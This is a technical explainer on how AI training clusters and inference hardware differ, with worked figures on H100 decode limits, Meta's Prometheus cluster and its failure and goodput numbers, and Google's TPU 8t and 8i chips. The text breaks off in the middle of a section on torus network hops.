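# AI training clusters and inference hardware: how they differ and how their size is measured

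## What training and inference ask of a chip

An AI training cluster is a group of specialized chips connected by a fast network so they can all work on one model at once. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference hardware runs the finished model for the people and programs that use it. Many companies use the same machines for both jobs, usually Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), though some chipmakers also sell separate products for each. Several companies have claimed to own the world's largest training cluster. These claims are hard to check because the ranking can change depending on whether clusters are compared by chip count, electric power, peak speed or what the chips are doing at a given moment.

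The chips are accelerators, processors for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work of a neural network. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are the best known. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices across a stack of layers. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Each layer multiplies every token's list of values by the layer's matrices and passes the result to the next layer. Training computes and applies changes to the parameters. Inference runs the model to produce output without changing the parameters. Serving is inference for users, usually under a limit on delay.

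### An example chip and an example model

Nvidia's H100, a GPU announced in 2022, is still the usual reference point for AI hardware. Its main memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, which the processor can read at 3.35 terabytes per second. The processor also contains SRAM, which is much faster but takes up far more room per byte, so there are only tens of megabytes of it. A large model therefore has to be stored in HBM, and the chip has to move the model's parameters to its arithmetic units every time it uses them.

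A chip's speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used for each value. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Scientific simulation often needs FP64, which uses 64. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second (teraFLOP/s) in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. Nvidia's page lists figures twice as high because they include the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that works only if a model's matrices contain zeros in a particular pattern. The lower, "dense" figures suit most models, but H100s usually reach only about 80 to 85 percent of them, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. The research institute Epoch AI also uses peak 8-bit speed to calculate the "H100-equivalents" by which it ranks the largest data centers.

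A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), fills 70 GB and just fits on one H100. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an openly released model with 80 layers, is an example.

### One token through training, prefill and decode

During training, the chips process a batch of millions of tokens in parallel, which is possible because the text already exists. In the forward pass, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each layer needs one matrix multiplication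 for the gradient of its own parameters and another for the error signal passed to the layer below. The total is 6 operations per parameter for each token, or 420 billion operations per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. At the end of the batch, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, adjusts every parameter once.

If "river" instead appears in a user's prompt, the chip processes it during prefill, the first stage of inference. The chip again processes all tokens in parallel, but there is no backward pass, so the work per token falls to 2 operations per parameter, or 140 billion. In every layer, the chip also computes two short lists of numbers from the token, called its key and its value. It uses these to take "river" into account when processing later tokens, a step called attention. The chip stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it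 doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

In the last case, "river" is part of the answer, which the chip generates one token at a time in decode, the second stage of inference. For each step, the chip runs the latest token through all 80 layers, reads the cached keys and values of every earlier token, adds the latest token's own to the cache, and selects the next token. Each token takes the same 140 billion operations on the parameters as in prefill. But each token depends on the one before, so one user's answer gives the chip only one token to work on at a time.

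### When memory sets the pace

Whether a chip's arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth limits a job depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it reads from memory. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of about 591 operations per byte. In what engineers call the roofline model, a job with a higher intensity than that is compute-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units are always busy and limit its speed. A job with a lower intensity is memory-bound, and its speed is bandwidth times intensity, however fast the arithmetic units are.

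Decoding for one user is far below the line. To produce a token, the chip must read all 70 GB of parameters, which takes about 21 ms at 3.35 TB/s, while the arithmetic takes about 0.07 ms. The intensity is 2 operations per byte, and the arithmetic units do useful work about 0.3% of the time. Prefill reads the same parameters but does far more arithmetic with them. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 141 ms, against the same 21 ms of reading. Prefill is therefore compute-bound, and so is training, for the same reason. For Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) reports roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

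An operator can narrow the gap by decoding for many users at once, since one reading of the parameters then serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the number at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

b* = pC / 2B

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the peak speed and B the memory bandwidth. For the example this comes to about 295 simultaneous users. Each additional user adds almost nothing to the total cost until that number is reached, after which every user waits longer and the cost per token no longer falls.

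Lower precision changes this number little if the stored parameters and the arithmetic use the same precision. In BF16 the H100 has half the speed but each parameter takes two bytes, so the number is again 295. Nvidia's later B200, which SemiAnalysis lists at 9,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, comes to about 281. Using 8-bit parameters with 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 halves the number to about 148.

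The 21 ms is a minimum, and real software can take much longer. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in plain PyTorch, the standard research software. With one of them, at a context of about 2,000 tokens, an H100 reached only 27 percent of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 reached about 81 percent. Chen attributes the difference to the time the host computer needs to launch each small piece of work, which leaves a fast chip idle. A test with a feature that launches the whole sequence at once made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 barely faster. That supports the explanation, but it raises the H100 only to about a third of its peak bandwidth, so something else must account for much of the loss. The study also comes from a single start-up and covers only small models. Commercial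 serving software already uses the feature, and a 70-billion-parameter model has more bytes to read per launch, so the losses in that case should be smaller.

### What the KV cache and the delay limit do to the 295

The figure of 295 covers only the parameters, which all users share. Each user also needs their own KV cache. How To Scale Your Model uses the example of serving Llama 3 70B, where the cache takes 160 KiB per token in 8-bit form, so a user with 32,000 tokens of context needs 5.3 GB. The H100 in the example has 10 GB left after loading the model, enough for one such user or about 30 users with 2,000 tokens each.

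Serving 295 users at the longer context would take 1.6 TB of cache and about 21 H100s. On those 21 chips, reading the caches would take about 22 ms per decode step, and arithmetic with the parameters 1 ms. Adding users would not help, because each one adds a cache to read as well as more arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes attention during decode as memory-bound whatever the batch size. Llama 3 reduces the problem by letting eight attention "heads" share each set of keys and values, but this raises the intensity of attention to only about 16 operations per byte, compared with the chip's ratio of 591. Even at modest contexts, from about 1,450 tokens per user, the caches of 295 users together are larger than the model. These figures fit the estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) that decode uses a single-digit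 percentage of a GPU's arithmetic capacity.

The other constraint is how long users will wait. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, calculates the tradeoff between total output and speed for each user, using a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips with contexts of about 8,000 tokens. With 4 users, a step takes at least 2.5 ms. With 256 users, it takes about 21 ms, so the system produces nearly eight times as many tokens per second in total, but each user's text appears about eight times more slowly. The large batch suits a company that processes documents overnight, but one that runs a chatbot or a coding assistant may need a much smaller one, and at quiet hours it may not have 256 requests to combine anyway.

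### Splitting a model to answer faster

Dividing the model among several chips can bring the time per token below 21 ms, because each chip then reads only its share of the parameters. The chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, so the network between them also affects the time per token.

Accelerators are connected by two networks. The scale-up network connects the chips within a server, rack or pod at very high speed. In a server with eight H100s, it carries 450 GB/s per chip in each direction (Nvidia's figure of 900 GB/s adds the two directions). In Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 racks, it connects 72 chips. The scale-out network connects servers, racks or pods to one another. SemiAnalysis lists its speed for the H100 as 400 gigabits per second per chip, or 50 GB/s, which is a ninth of the speed inside the server.

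Erdil's simplest formula for split models assumes four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond each time data pass from one chip to the next. Applied to the 80 layers of the example, for one user with a short context, it gives these figures:

| H100s per copy of the model | Reading parameters | Waiting for the network | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | none | 20.9 ms |
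| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 3.8 ms |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.8 ms |

Past about 16 chips, adding hardware makes the answer slower. In practice the best number is probably lower, because a group of 16 H100s extends over two servers and the delay between servers is longer than a microsecond. More bandwidth on the network would hardly help here. What the chips exchange for one user is a list of 8,192 values, about 16 KB, which a 450 GB/s link carries in 0.04 microseconds; nearly all of the microsecond is fixed delay. (With hundreds of users in the batch the messages grow to megabytes, and bandwidth counts again.)

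Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about large groups in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of theoretical limits from Nvidia's research division. In their model of a chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth, Llama 3 70B runs at 486 tokens per second for one user on 8 chips and at 2,100 on 128, so even here 16 times the chips give only 4.3 times the speed. They differ from Erdil mostly in what they assume about delay. In Erdil's formula, the time per exchange grows with the number of chips, as it does when data travel around a ring. Davies and colleagues fix it at 1.5 microseconds for large groups, based on what the fastest existing links can do. They agree with Erdil that this delay is decisive, and find that extra memory bandwidth is wasted unless an exchange takes around one microsecond.

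### What training needs

Training has no user waiting for the next word. Its first problem is space. Serving the example model takes 70 GB plus caches. Ordinary mixed-precision training, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit values, needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter that the arithmetic uses
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the parameter, so that small changes do not vanish in rounding
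- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the usual optimizer, Adam, maintains

That makes 1.12 TB, or at least 14 H100s for a single copy of the model. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, counts only 10 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the gradient and the 32-bit copy. Neither count includes activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. For a model of 13 billion parameters, the same textbook estimates 2.5 TB of activations in training. Serving that model takes 26 GB for 16-bit parameters and almost nothing for activations. Engineers can reduce the activation memory needed on each training chip by spreading the activations over more chips or recomputing some of them.

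The second problem is keeping many copies of the model identical. Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 16 GPUs and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of a step, each copy has a different gradient, and all of them must apply the same average to stay identical. Each GPU holds a sixteenth of its copy's gradient, which is 8.75 GB in 16-bit form. The exchange moves roughly twice that amount, once to sum the gradients and once to distribute the result. At 50 GB/s per GPU, this takes about 0.35 s per step.

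How much a 0.35 s exchange matters depends on how long the rest of the step takes. Suppose a cluster of 16,384 H100s holds 1,024 copies of the model and trains on batches of 16 million tokens. Its model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. If MFU is 40 percent without the exchange, a step takes about 1.0 s. Adding 0.35 s to the end of each step would lower MFU to 30 percent and slow training by about a quarter.

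The exchange can start before the backward pass ends. The pass finishes the top layers first, and their gradients can travel while the chips work on the layers below. This overlap is standard practice, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, treats it as one of the main ways to keep chips from idling. In the example, the backward pass lasts about 0.7 s, so the exchange fits inside it. But with twice as many GPUs and the same batch, the backward pass shrinks to 0.35 s while the exchange takes as long as before, and any further growth leaves chips waiting for the network. Builders of training clusters therefore pay for bandwidth between racks. A few extra microseconds of delay make little difference to messages of several gigabytes, but in decode, where each token requires over 300 small exchanges and the chips have nothing else to do in the meantime,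 these delays are most of the time that splitting the model adds.

### Ma and Patterson's case for different hardware

In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, argue that the standard chip design suits training and prefill but not decode. That design combines a very large processor with as much arithmetic capacity as possible, several stacks of HBM and a network built for bandwidth. They argue that memory and interconnect latency limit decode, so designers should work on those instead of compute. Google has since announced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and serving (TPU 8i).

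Part of Ma and Patterson's evidence is that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. The newest chips only partly fit this trend. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the B200 performs about 563 FP8 operations per byte of bandwidth, slightly fewer than the H100's 591, and the ratio has grown only for users who move to FP4. Cost may be the stronger argument. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 price. Models also need more memory than they used to. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. This saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold every sub-network. Longer contexts and long chains of reasoning also enlarge the KV cache.

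Researchers have proposed four ways to ease the memory and network limits on inference. High Bandwidth Flash would stack flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, as HBM stacks ordinary memory. One stack could hold 512 GB, against 48 GB for a current HBM4 stack with the same read speed. Flash responds slowly and wears out with writing, so it could store parameters, which do not change during inference, but not a KV cache that grows with every token. The second proposal, processing-near-memory, puts small processors next to the memory chips, for two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. The third stacks memory and logic vertically, which shortens the path between them further but makes cooling harder. Because decode needs little arithmetic, the logic can run slowly and stay cool. The fourth is a low-delay network with fewer hops between chips, switches that add up partial results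 as they pass through, and small messages that go straight into SRAM.

Ma and Patterson present these as research directions with "ballpark" figures, and nobody can yet say how they would perform in a large serving system. Their diagnosis has stronger support. Using a different method, Davies and colleagues found that decode for few users occupies at most 1 percent of a chip's matrix arithmetic. They also found exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model that becomes compute-bound in decode with many users and short contexts. Prefill needs the arithmetic in any case. Many operators therefore run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips over the network. They can then choose how many chips to use and how to split the model for each stage.

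## Meta's Prometheus: a training cluster at work

Prometheus is a cluster that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, to train its largest AI models. It has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse models on the finished first phase. It also gives figures for how often the training of Muse Wonder, one of the newest of these models, was interrupted and how much of the time it made progress.

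### Racks, networks and buildings

The GPUs at Prometheus work most closely in groups of 72, connected by NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network. Nvidia's standard GB200 design puts all 72 in one rack, but Meta spreads them over two neighboring racks and joins the halves with cables. This leaves room for one CPU per GPU instead of one for every two, and the extra CPUs let Meta attach twice as many network cards.

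*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 83,000 GB200s in five buildings. The cluster is unnamed but is probably part of Prometheus, since it has the same two-rack units and belongs to a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. Its scale-out network carries 100 GB/s per GPU, twice as much as Nvidia's standard design. At that speed, the gradient exchange in the earlier example would take about 0.18 seconds instead of 0.35. Data traveling between units pass through up to three levels of switches, which use 8 to 9 percent of the site's power.

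Another network layer, which Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) calls backend aggregation, connects the buildings. It also connects the two types of network that Meta uses for its GPUs. Without these links, the site would be several separate clusters.

Engineers still have to keep GPUs that share a layer's matrices in the same unit, because the links outside it are much slower than NVLink. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* cites a test in which Hugging Face moved the traffic between such GPUs from NVLink to a slower network, and training slowed by 43 percent. Separate copies of the model exchange gradients only once per step, so they can be in different units or even different buildings.

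### More GPUs at lower power

Ardestani and colleagues consider electricity a tighter limit on AI data centers than the supply of chips. Their site has 150 megawatts for its computing equipment. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts. The site could power about 74,000 GPUs at that setting, or about 86,000 at 960 watts. Each GPU would be about 4 percent slower at the lower setting, but the whole cluster would do about 11 percent more work. Meta chose 960 watts, and other constraints, such as the number of connections on a network switch, brought the total to about 83,000 GPUs. Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring actual consumption.

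A chip count can be misleading. By the same calculation, Meta could have run 108,000 H100s on 150 megawatts, but the team estimates that the 86,000 GB200s would do 1.9 times as much training.

### Why one slow GPU slows all the others

Prometheus trains synchronously, so every copy of the model has to finish a step before any copy can begin the next, because the next step starts from the average of all their gradients. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) notes that the slowest transfer therefore limits the speed of the whole job. The slowest GPU limits it too. If one of 83,000 GPUs needs 10 percent longer for its share of the arithmetic, the others wait, and the run can lose about 9 percent of its speed, roughly as much as it would lose if 7,500 GPUs were removed.

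This affects how Meta saves power when part of the site gets close to its limit. Suppose 1,000 GPUs in a run must use 100 kilowatts less. Taking 100 watts from each slows the run by several percent. Taking 500 watts from only 200 of them saves as much power, but the whole run waits for 200 GPUs with half their usual power. Meta's control software, Dimmer, therefore lowers the limit gradually for all the racks on an overloaded circuit. If several jobs share the circuit, it tries to spare the largest.

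Synchronous training also makes the site's power consumption swing, because the GPUs compute and then pause together to exchange data. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports that the swings reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. Swings of that size can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues fill the pauses with dummy arithmetic, which can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3 percent. A cluster's electricity use is therefore a poor measure of how much training it is doing, since some of the power may go to dummy arithmetic.

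### What happens when a GPU fails

If a GPU fails completely, the exchange of gradients can't finish and the run stops. Operators usually recover using a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. They replace the failed machine, all the GPUs load the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the steps it had done since that checkpoint was saved.

*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the times that Meta uses to plan its clusters. The run saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, and each save takes 50 milliseconds. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys about 125 seconds of work. Detecting it takes another 60 seconds, and restarting the job takes 6 minutes. The run therefore loses about 9 minutes to each failure, two thirds of it to the restart,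 so a faster restart would help much more than more frequent checkpoints. Results from *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator that its developers checked against Meta's internal failure data, support this. Of all the values they varied, only the recovery time and the wait for a spare machine had much effect on the length of a run.

The 9-minute figure applies only if a replacement is ready. Repairs take about 24 hours in Quirk and colleagues' model, far too long for a run to wait, so Meta has to keep some GPUs idle as spares. The team compared several arrangements for a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs. If the run uses all 72 GPUs in a unit, one failure takes the whole unit out of the run, and 8.6 percent of the units must be kept as spares. If the run uses only 64 and leaves 8 idle, one of the 8 can usually replace a failed GPU, and only 1.4 percent of whole units are needed as a further reserve.

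Keeping 8 of 72 GPUs idle leaves more GPUs without work, but the other 64 can use the electricity this saves to run 3.4 percent faster. In the model, this makes the arrangement with 8 spares about 2 percent better overall. Engineers also tend to split AI models across a power-of-two number of GPUs, so 64 is convenient. For example, a mixture-of-experts model split over 64 GPUs fits inside one unit and can send all its traffic between experts over NVLink.

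Large reserves are common elsewhere too. In *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, Prabhudev and Ketkar write that companies can end up buying 10 to 20 percent more hardware than they need. Both work at Google, which sells cloud services meant to reduce this reserve, but Meta's reserve of 8 in 72 (11 percent) is within their range.

Training can also continue without the copy of the model that failed. In the earlier example, 16,384 H100s held 1,024 copies of a model, with 16 GPUs each. If one copy fails, the other 1,023 can average their own gradients and continue with a batch 0.1 percent smaller. Once the failed copy has a new machine, it can get the current parameters from one of the others, so no copy has to reload a checkpoint. This works less well for very large models, because one copy may occupy thousands of GPUs and dropping it removes a large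 part of the cluster. The software also has to detect the failure quickly and rearrange the gradient exchange while the run continues.

As training runs grow, they may need a way to continue through hardware failures. *SPARe* (2026) simulates training on more than 100,000 GPUs with extra copies of the work, so that a failure need not stop the run. Under the harshest settings, a simulated run that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time the other methods took to finish training. Those settings made restarts especially slow, so the result shows what can happen at this size but does not predict what will happen at Meta.

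### How often failures interrupt a run

Lee and colleagues report a mean of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for the Muse Wonder runs. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so the average number of hours between interruptions is 47,000 divided by the number of GPUs, and larger runs are interrupted more often. After the runs, Meta raised the mean to more than 54,000 GPU-hours through further changes, including firmware fixes.

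The table applies the 47,000 figure to runs of different sizes. One column uses 9 minutes per failure, from Quirk and colleagues' model. The other uses 30 minutes per failure, from Vashishtha's example, where the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to recover.

| GPUs in one run | Average time between interruptions | Time lost at 9 minutes each | Time lost at 30 minutes each |
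|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5.9 hours | 3% | 9% |
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 5% | 17% |
| 50,000 | 56 minutes | 16% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 32% | nearly all |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | nearly all | nearly all |

Recovery methods that are good enough for 8,000 GPUs would be useless for 100,000. The calculation assumes that every interruption stops the whole run, which would not be true if the run could drop failed copies of the model and continue. It also assumes that the interruption rate per GPU stays the same as the run grows, which would not be true if a network fault affected many machines at once.

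GPUs do not seem to have become much more reliable since Llama 3. Meta counted 466 interruptions of that model's training in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per 46,000 GPU-hours (one per 51,000 without the 47 planned ones). According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, GPUs and their memory caused half of the unexpected failures. The interruption rate for Muse Wonder is nearly the same, but Ardestani and colleagues estimate that a GB200 does about 2.4 times as much training per hour as an H100. Meta therefore gets much more training done between interruptions than it did in 2024.

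### What the goodput figures mean

Goodput is the share of a run's time or capacity that produces lasting progress. Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85 percent for the pretraining of Muse Wonder and more than 90 percent for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers, called rollouts, and then trains on them according to their scores. Goodput may be higher in reinforcement learning because machines that generate rollouts depend less on one another than machines that exchange gradients. The reinforcement learning runs may also have been smaller.

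Companies define goodput differently. Prabhudev and Ketkar define it as the useful computation completed per unit of time, which is a speed rather than a percentage. Vashishtha uses the share of paid-for computing that improves the model, so idle spare GPUs count as a loss. Meta's researchers have also used a narrower measure, the effective training time ratio. *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters* defines this ratio as a job's productive time divided by the time available to it, which leaves out GPUs waiting as spares.

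Quirk and colleagues include the spares in total GPU time, and in their model only 68.5 percent of that time is productive in the arrangement with 64 working GPUs and 8 spares. (They then multiply this by the size of the cluster and by two factors for speed, so their "goodput" is a number of GPUs, about 61,000.) Excluding the idle spares raises the 68.5 percent to about 78. That is closer to the 85 percent for Muse Wonder, so Lee and colleagues probably count only the GPUs that belong to a run. The model's assumptions also imply more frequent interruptions, about one every 38,000 GPU-hours.

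Goodput doesn't measure how fast the GPUs compute while the run is making progress, but MFU does. A run with badly written software could have 90 percent goodput and 15 percent MFU, because its GPUs would be training almost all the time, but slowly. The interruption rate doesn't measure the size of the run. One run on 100,000 GPUs and ten runs on 10,000 each could have the same mean of 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions.

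The two figures together allow a rough guess at the size of the run. If all the lost time in pretraining came from failures, at 9 minutes each, a 15 percent loss would mean about one interruption an hour, which implies about 47,000 GPUs. The run could have been larger if Meta recovers faster than that, or smaller if it also lost time in other ways. Either way, the figures for Muse Wonder are no evidence that Meta has trained one model on all of Prometheus.

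### From a million GPUs to useful training

Lee and colleagues expect the finished Prometheus to have about 1 million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". If Meta keeps 8 of every 72 as spares, about 889,000 work at any time. At 85 percent goodput, they make as much progress as 756,000 GPUs that never stop. Assuming an MFU of 40 percent, they would do as much useful arithmetic as about 302,000 GPUs running at peak speed.

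If the 85 percent already includes the spares, the result before MFU is 850,000 instead of 756,000. If the 68.5 percent from Quirk and colleagues' model is more accurate, the result is 685,000. All three figures assume that every GPU at the site is used for training rather than for serving or small experiments.

The larger problem is that 85 percent would be very hard to reach in a single run of this size. Even at the improved rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a run on a million GPUs would stop every 3.2 minutes. To lose only 15 percent of its time, it would have to recover and repeat any lost work in under half a minute. Meta would need to avoid most full restarts or make its hardware nearly 20 times more reliable. It seems more likely that the million GPUs will do several jobs at once.

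Prometheus will also probably need more than its planned power if Meta wants to reach a million GPUs. In February 2026, Meta said that the cluster would deliver 1 gigawatt when complete. The 83,000 GPUs that Ardestani and colleagues describe use about 1.8 kilowatts each, including their share of the network and other equipment. At that rate, 1 gigawatt is enough for about 550,000 GPUs, and a million would need 1.8 gigawatts. Newer GPUs are unlikely to use less power, since the GB200's limit is well above the H100's 700 watts.

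### How a serving fleet differs

A company that serves a model also runs many copies of it, but the copies don't exchange gradients or wait for each other. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies on eight GPUs each. If one GPU fails, its copy stops, and the requests it was answering lose their KV caches. The system can send those requests to other copies, which process the prompts again. Some users wait a few seconds longer, and the fleet loses 0.1 percent of its capacity until the repair. In a synchronous training run on the same 8,000 GPUs, the failure would stop all of them for 9 minutes.

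The difference is smaller for models that need many GPUs per copy. If one copy fills a 72-GPU unit, a single failure can stop all 72 GPUs. A slow connection inside the unit also delays every answer from that copy, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe such delays as a direct cause of slower responses for users. But neither problem affects other copies of the model.

Operators can also update a serving fleet a few machines at a time. Meta (2024) describes this as normal for ordinary servers, which can run different software versions for a while. Training jobs depend more closely on the hardware, so Meta has to keep much of the software the same on all the machines in a job.

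Power cuts disrupt training less than they disrupt a service with users waiting, because a training run can go back to its last checkpoint. To save time, Meta put some of Prometheus's GPUs in lightweight structures. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* found no backup generators in this design and suggested that Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest days. A training run would lose hours, but a company serving a chatbot from such a building would need enough free capacity at another site to take over its users.

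## Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i: separate chips for training and serving

A company that trains and serves models on the same GPUs can change how it connects and manages them for each job, but not the chips themselves. In April 2026 Google announced two new chips instead. TPU 8t is mainly for pretraining, and TPU 8i is mainly for serving and for generating the rollouts used in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

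| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed | 12.6 petaFLOP/s | 10.1 petaFLOP/s |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| FP4 operations per byte of bandwidth | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in a pod | 9,600 | 1,152 (up to 1,024 active) |
| Network within the pod | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Special unit | SparseCore | Collectives Acceleration Engine |

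A petaFLOP/s is 1,000 teraFLOP/s, and a pod is a group of chips that share one scale-up network. The TPU 8t and TPU 8i both use Google's Axion processors as host computers. They also share a software stack, so code written for Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, runs on either.

### More arithmetic or more memory

The 8t has a 25 percent higher peak arithmetic speed, and the 8i has 32 percent more memory bandwidth. In 4-bit form, the example model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB, which the 8i can read from memory in 4.1 ms and the 8t in 5.4 ms. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.01 ms on either chip, so the 8t's extra speed saves almost no time in decode for a single user. The 8t is faster in prefill. At peak speed, it would process a prompt of 2,000 tokens in 22 ms, and the 8i would take 28 ms.

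By Erdil's formula, with 4-bit parameters, reading and arithmetic take equally long at a batch of about 483 users on the 8t and 294 on the 8i. The 8i's figure is almost the same as those of Nvidia's general-purpose H100 (295) and B200 (281), so by this measure only the 8t is unusual. It has so much arithmetic capacity for its bandwidth that a decode batch would rarely be large enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

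The 8t has about 11 percent less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* cites Next Platform's analysis that Google runs the memory more slowly to get more usable chips and lower the cost of each. This tradeoff would be a bad one for a decode chip, but training loses little from it because it reuses each parameter for so many tokens.

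The 8i's larger memory also leaves more room for KV caches. After loading the 35 GB model, an 8t could hold the caches of 34 users with 32,000 tokens each, while an 8i could hold 47 users' caches.

The difference in SRAM is larger still. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the 8i's 384 MB keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". For Llama 3 70B, whose cache takes 160 KiB per token, 384 MB holds about 2,300 tokens, or 7 percent of one 32,000-token conversation. The 1,024 active chips in a pod have 393 GB of SRAM in total, enough for the caches of about 74 conversations of that length. The claim can be true only if the model has a much smaller cache or the operator spreads the cache over many chips. Vahdat says that Google sized the SRAM for reasoning models "at production scale" but doesn't say which models or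 how many users. The parameters of a large model stay in HBM, whereas Groq's and Cerebras's designs keep the whole model in SRAM.

### What SparseCore and the Collectives Acceleration Engine do

Matrix units do most of the work in both chips. Each chip also has a smaller unit for tasks that matrix units handle badly.

The 8t's SparseCore was originally designed for recommendation models, which rank videos, ads or search results. These models keep a list of values for every video or product in embedding tables, which can be so large that they have to be spread over many chips. Each prediction needs only a few rows from scattered places in the tables. SparseCore fetches those rows from the memory of its own chip or of others and combines them. In the backward pass, it writes the updated rows back. The matrix units can do other work meanwhile.

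Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that SparseCores take up about 5 percent of a chip's area and power. Recommendation models fell from 61 percent of the work on Google's TPUs in 2016 to about 25 percent in 2022. Transformers, the type of network used for large language models, now account for 74 percent of Google's internal workload on its training TPUs. SparseCores are also used for transformers, because they can add up gradients from different chips while the matrix units compute.

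The 8i has one Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE) in place of SparseCores. A "collective" is an operation in which several processors combine their results, such as adding partial results when a layer is split across them. The CAE does the addition and synchronizes the processors. Gupta and Mugazambi say it makes the on-chip part of a collective up to five times faster.

How much that helps depends on how many chips share the model. The example model needs 320 collectives per token, four in each of its 80 layers. If the on-chip part of each takes 1 microsecond without the CAE and 0.2 with it, the CAE saves about 0.26 ms per token. That is small next to the 4.1 ms that one 8i needs to read the parameters, but it is about half of the 0.5 ms that eight chips would need. Data also take time to travel between chips, and the CAE does not reduce that time.

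### Sixteen hops or seven

Google's training TPUs have used a torus since the second generation. In a 3D torus, each chip links directly to six neighbors, to its left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. The last chip in every row also links back to the first, forming a ring. A message between chips that are not neighbors passes through the chips in between, and each link it crosses is one hop.

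Gupta and Mugazambi work out the longest trip for 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus. Because the rows are rings, a message never has to go more than halfway around any of them:

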